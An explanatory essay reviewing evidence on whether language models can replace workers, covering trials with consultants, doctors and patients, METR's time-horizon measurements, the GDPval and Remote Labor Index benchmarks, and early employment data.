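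On the brand case, GPT-4 raised the share of consultants who got the answer wrong from 15.5% to 29.4%, and to 40% among those who also had training. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08), so it isn't safe to conclude that the training did harm, for example by making people trust the model more.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for an employer. The graders, who did not know the right answer, preferred the reports written with GPT-4, even among reports that recommended the wrong brand. A manager who judges a report by how well it argues would therefore have been more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also mention a real example of polished work that was wrong, in which lawyers in New York filed briefs citing six non-existent cases.

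Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) adds that GPT-4 helped weaker consultants most. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31% on the shoe launch, compared with 11% for those in the upper half. Part of this gap is probably due to chance, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help.

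The study gives no estimate of how much of a consultant's work GPT-4 could do, because the researchers chose the tasks according to how well they expected it to do them. They also included only one task of the kind GPT-4 got wrong. The study does show that tasks GPT-4 does well and tasks it gets wrong can be part of the same job and seem equally hard to the people doing them, which the researchers call a "jagged frontier". The results are evidence about replacing consultants only at single tasks, and that evidence is indirect because every consultant with GPT-4 was still there to check and edit its work.

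### Doctors who did worse than the model

A trial with doctors did include GPT-4 working alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, and gave them an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources.

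The scoring gave credit for more than the final answer. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
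| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The doctors' estimated benefit from GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone beat the doctors working without it by an estimated 16 points, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because the researchers ran it only three times on the six cases.

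If those 16 points are about right, the doctors with GPT-4 could have scored much higher by copying its answers. It is unclear why they didn't. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors' prompts were poor, since the doctors had no training in writing them, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The doctors may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial tested neither explanation.

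The consultants seem to have erred by relying on GPT-4 when it was wrong, and the doctors by getting little from it when it was right. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee that the strengths of person and model will be combined. How well people perform with a model is also a poor measure of what the model can do, which sceptics sometimes forget when they cite trials like the one with the doctors.

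Doctors sometimes benefit from using GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care.

GPT-4's result when working alone is real evidence that a model could replace a doctor at diagnosing patients from written cases. Goh and colleagues nevertheless warn against letting a model diagnose without supervision. GPT-4 did well after a clinician had already interviewed and examined each patient, decided what was worth recording and written a summary.

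### Patients who asked a model themselves

An Oxford study examined what happens without that clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine that they had a medical problem at home. The study tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Command R+, but not the original GPT-4.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to choose a response on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some could ask one of the three models, while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

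The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used a model named a relevant condition in their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

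Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge in two ways. They often left out symptoms that mattered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. Participants also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right. Based on the figures above, at least about half of the participants whose model had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer.

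Some of the errors came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This study also tested the exam argument almost directly, using 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about the same conditions. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, but these scores had little relation to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model got over 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Conversations with simulated patients, played by another language model, also predicted people's results poorly, because the simulated patients did better than real people.

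The result is evidence against all three models as replacements for a doctor in one part of the job, the first conversation with a patient. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. However, none of the participants talked to a doctor, so the study didn't measure how much better one would have done with the same people. The participants were also paid volunteers acting out an illness, and none of the models was a reasoning model. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

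### How METR measures a time horizon

The medical cases took minutes. To find out whether models can complete longer pieces of work, METR, the organisation behind the trial in which programmers misjudged their own speed, measures what it calls a time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

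1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly in software, from picking out a certain type of file (3 seconds) to making a program for testing share-trading strategies run much faster (8 hours). The current set has 228.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and take a typical time from those who succeed. For a few tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.
3. Have the model attempt each task about eight times, with tools such as the ability to run code.
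4. Fit a curve to the results and read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the formula gives it an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. For a 95% chance, the task must be only about two minutes long, so a "one-hour" model is reliable only on very short tasks. The 12-minute figure matches what Kwa and colleagues found, which was that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50%. They did not have enough data to measure horizons at 95% with confidence, so the two-minute figure is only what the curve implies.

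### From minutes to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9. This helps explain how GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but not do a lawyer's job. Much of the exam consists of short tasks, multiple-choice questions that take a person about two minutes each. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks don't involve legal work.

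Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them it kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in eight it gave up or handed in its work too early. Only six resulted from bad reasoning or mental arithmetic. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 repeated failed actions in just two of 32 failures, but abandoned the task early in 16. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

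Newer models have much longer horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 200 times GPT-4's figure, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do nearly every task in the set, the curve is of little use for estimating how much longer a task it could complete.

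A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that this does not mean the model can work alone for 16 hours. If the old ratio still holds, the model would manage tasks of only about three or four hours at an 80% success rate.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed, and METR timed skilled people who were new to the particular task. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At that rate, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take about one to three hours for the employee the model would replace.

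METR's tasks are also limited to work that a program can score, which is where reinforcement learning, or training by reward, works best, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a situation that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But they improved at about the same rate on both, so there was no sign that messiness was a barrier they could not overcome.

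Time horizons are evidence of how well models can replace people at tasks, mainly in software, and the newest figures are strong evidence that models can carry out long sequences of steps. They don't test whether a model can remember earlier work, as a job requires, because each attempt starts afresh. They also don't test whether it can find the problem and work out what needs doing, because someone else has already found the problem and written the instructions.

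### Two benchmarks of paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 use a wider range of paid work and give very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

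The other benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It uses complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, animations and small games. An AI system succeeds on a project if a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

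There are at least three reasons for the gap. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suit language models, while many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional design. GDPval also gives the model precise instructions for one piece of work. Finally, a whole project has more parts that can go wrong. If a project has five required parts, and a system has an independent 50% chance of doing each one acceptably, it will complete about 3% of such projects (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). A system can therefore be about as good as an expert on single pieces of work and still rarely complete a whole project.

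GDPval is therefore evidence about whether AI can replace people at tasks. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether it can replace a freelancer in a job, though the system doesn't have to find clients or agree with them on what they want. Both sets of figures are from 2025, when METR's time horizons were still only a few hours, and today's models may do much better.

### What has happened to employment

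Experiments inside firms have mostly found time savings on particular tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 7,137 workers in 66 large firms who used Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant based on GPT-4. They spent 31% less time on email and finished documents 5% to 25% faster. These savings are useful, but they only speed up parts of a job that a person still has to do.

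Results vary more when the work is less structured. In a study that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, small business owners in Kenya who could ask an AI assistant for advice did no better on average. The stronger owners gained and the weaker ones lost, the reverse of the pattern among the consultants. A shoe launch with 18 written instructions is easy to hand to a model, but the owner of a struggling shop has to know what to ask and which advice to ignore.

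There is some evidence of people losing work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of online labour markets, which found that generative AI had reduced employment and earnings for freelancers in the affected occupations. One would expect to see this first in freelance work, because clients buy one task at a time and can stop buying without dismissing anyone.

The newest evidence on ordinary employment is *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI was pushing people out of work generally. Junior staff often do the short, well-specified tasks that models are best at, so models replacing those tasks could produce such a gap even if no model can do a junior's whole job. Firms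 might also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect better models soon, in which case the gap would partly reflect employers' beliefs about AI.
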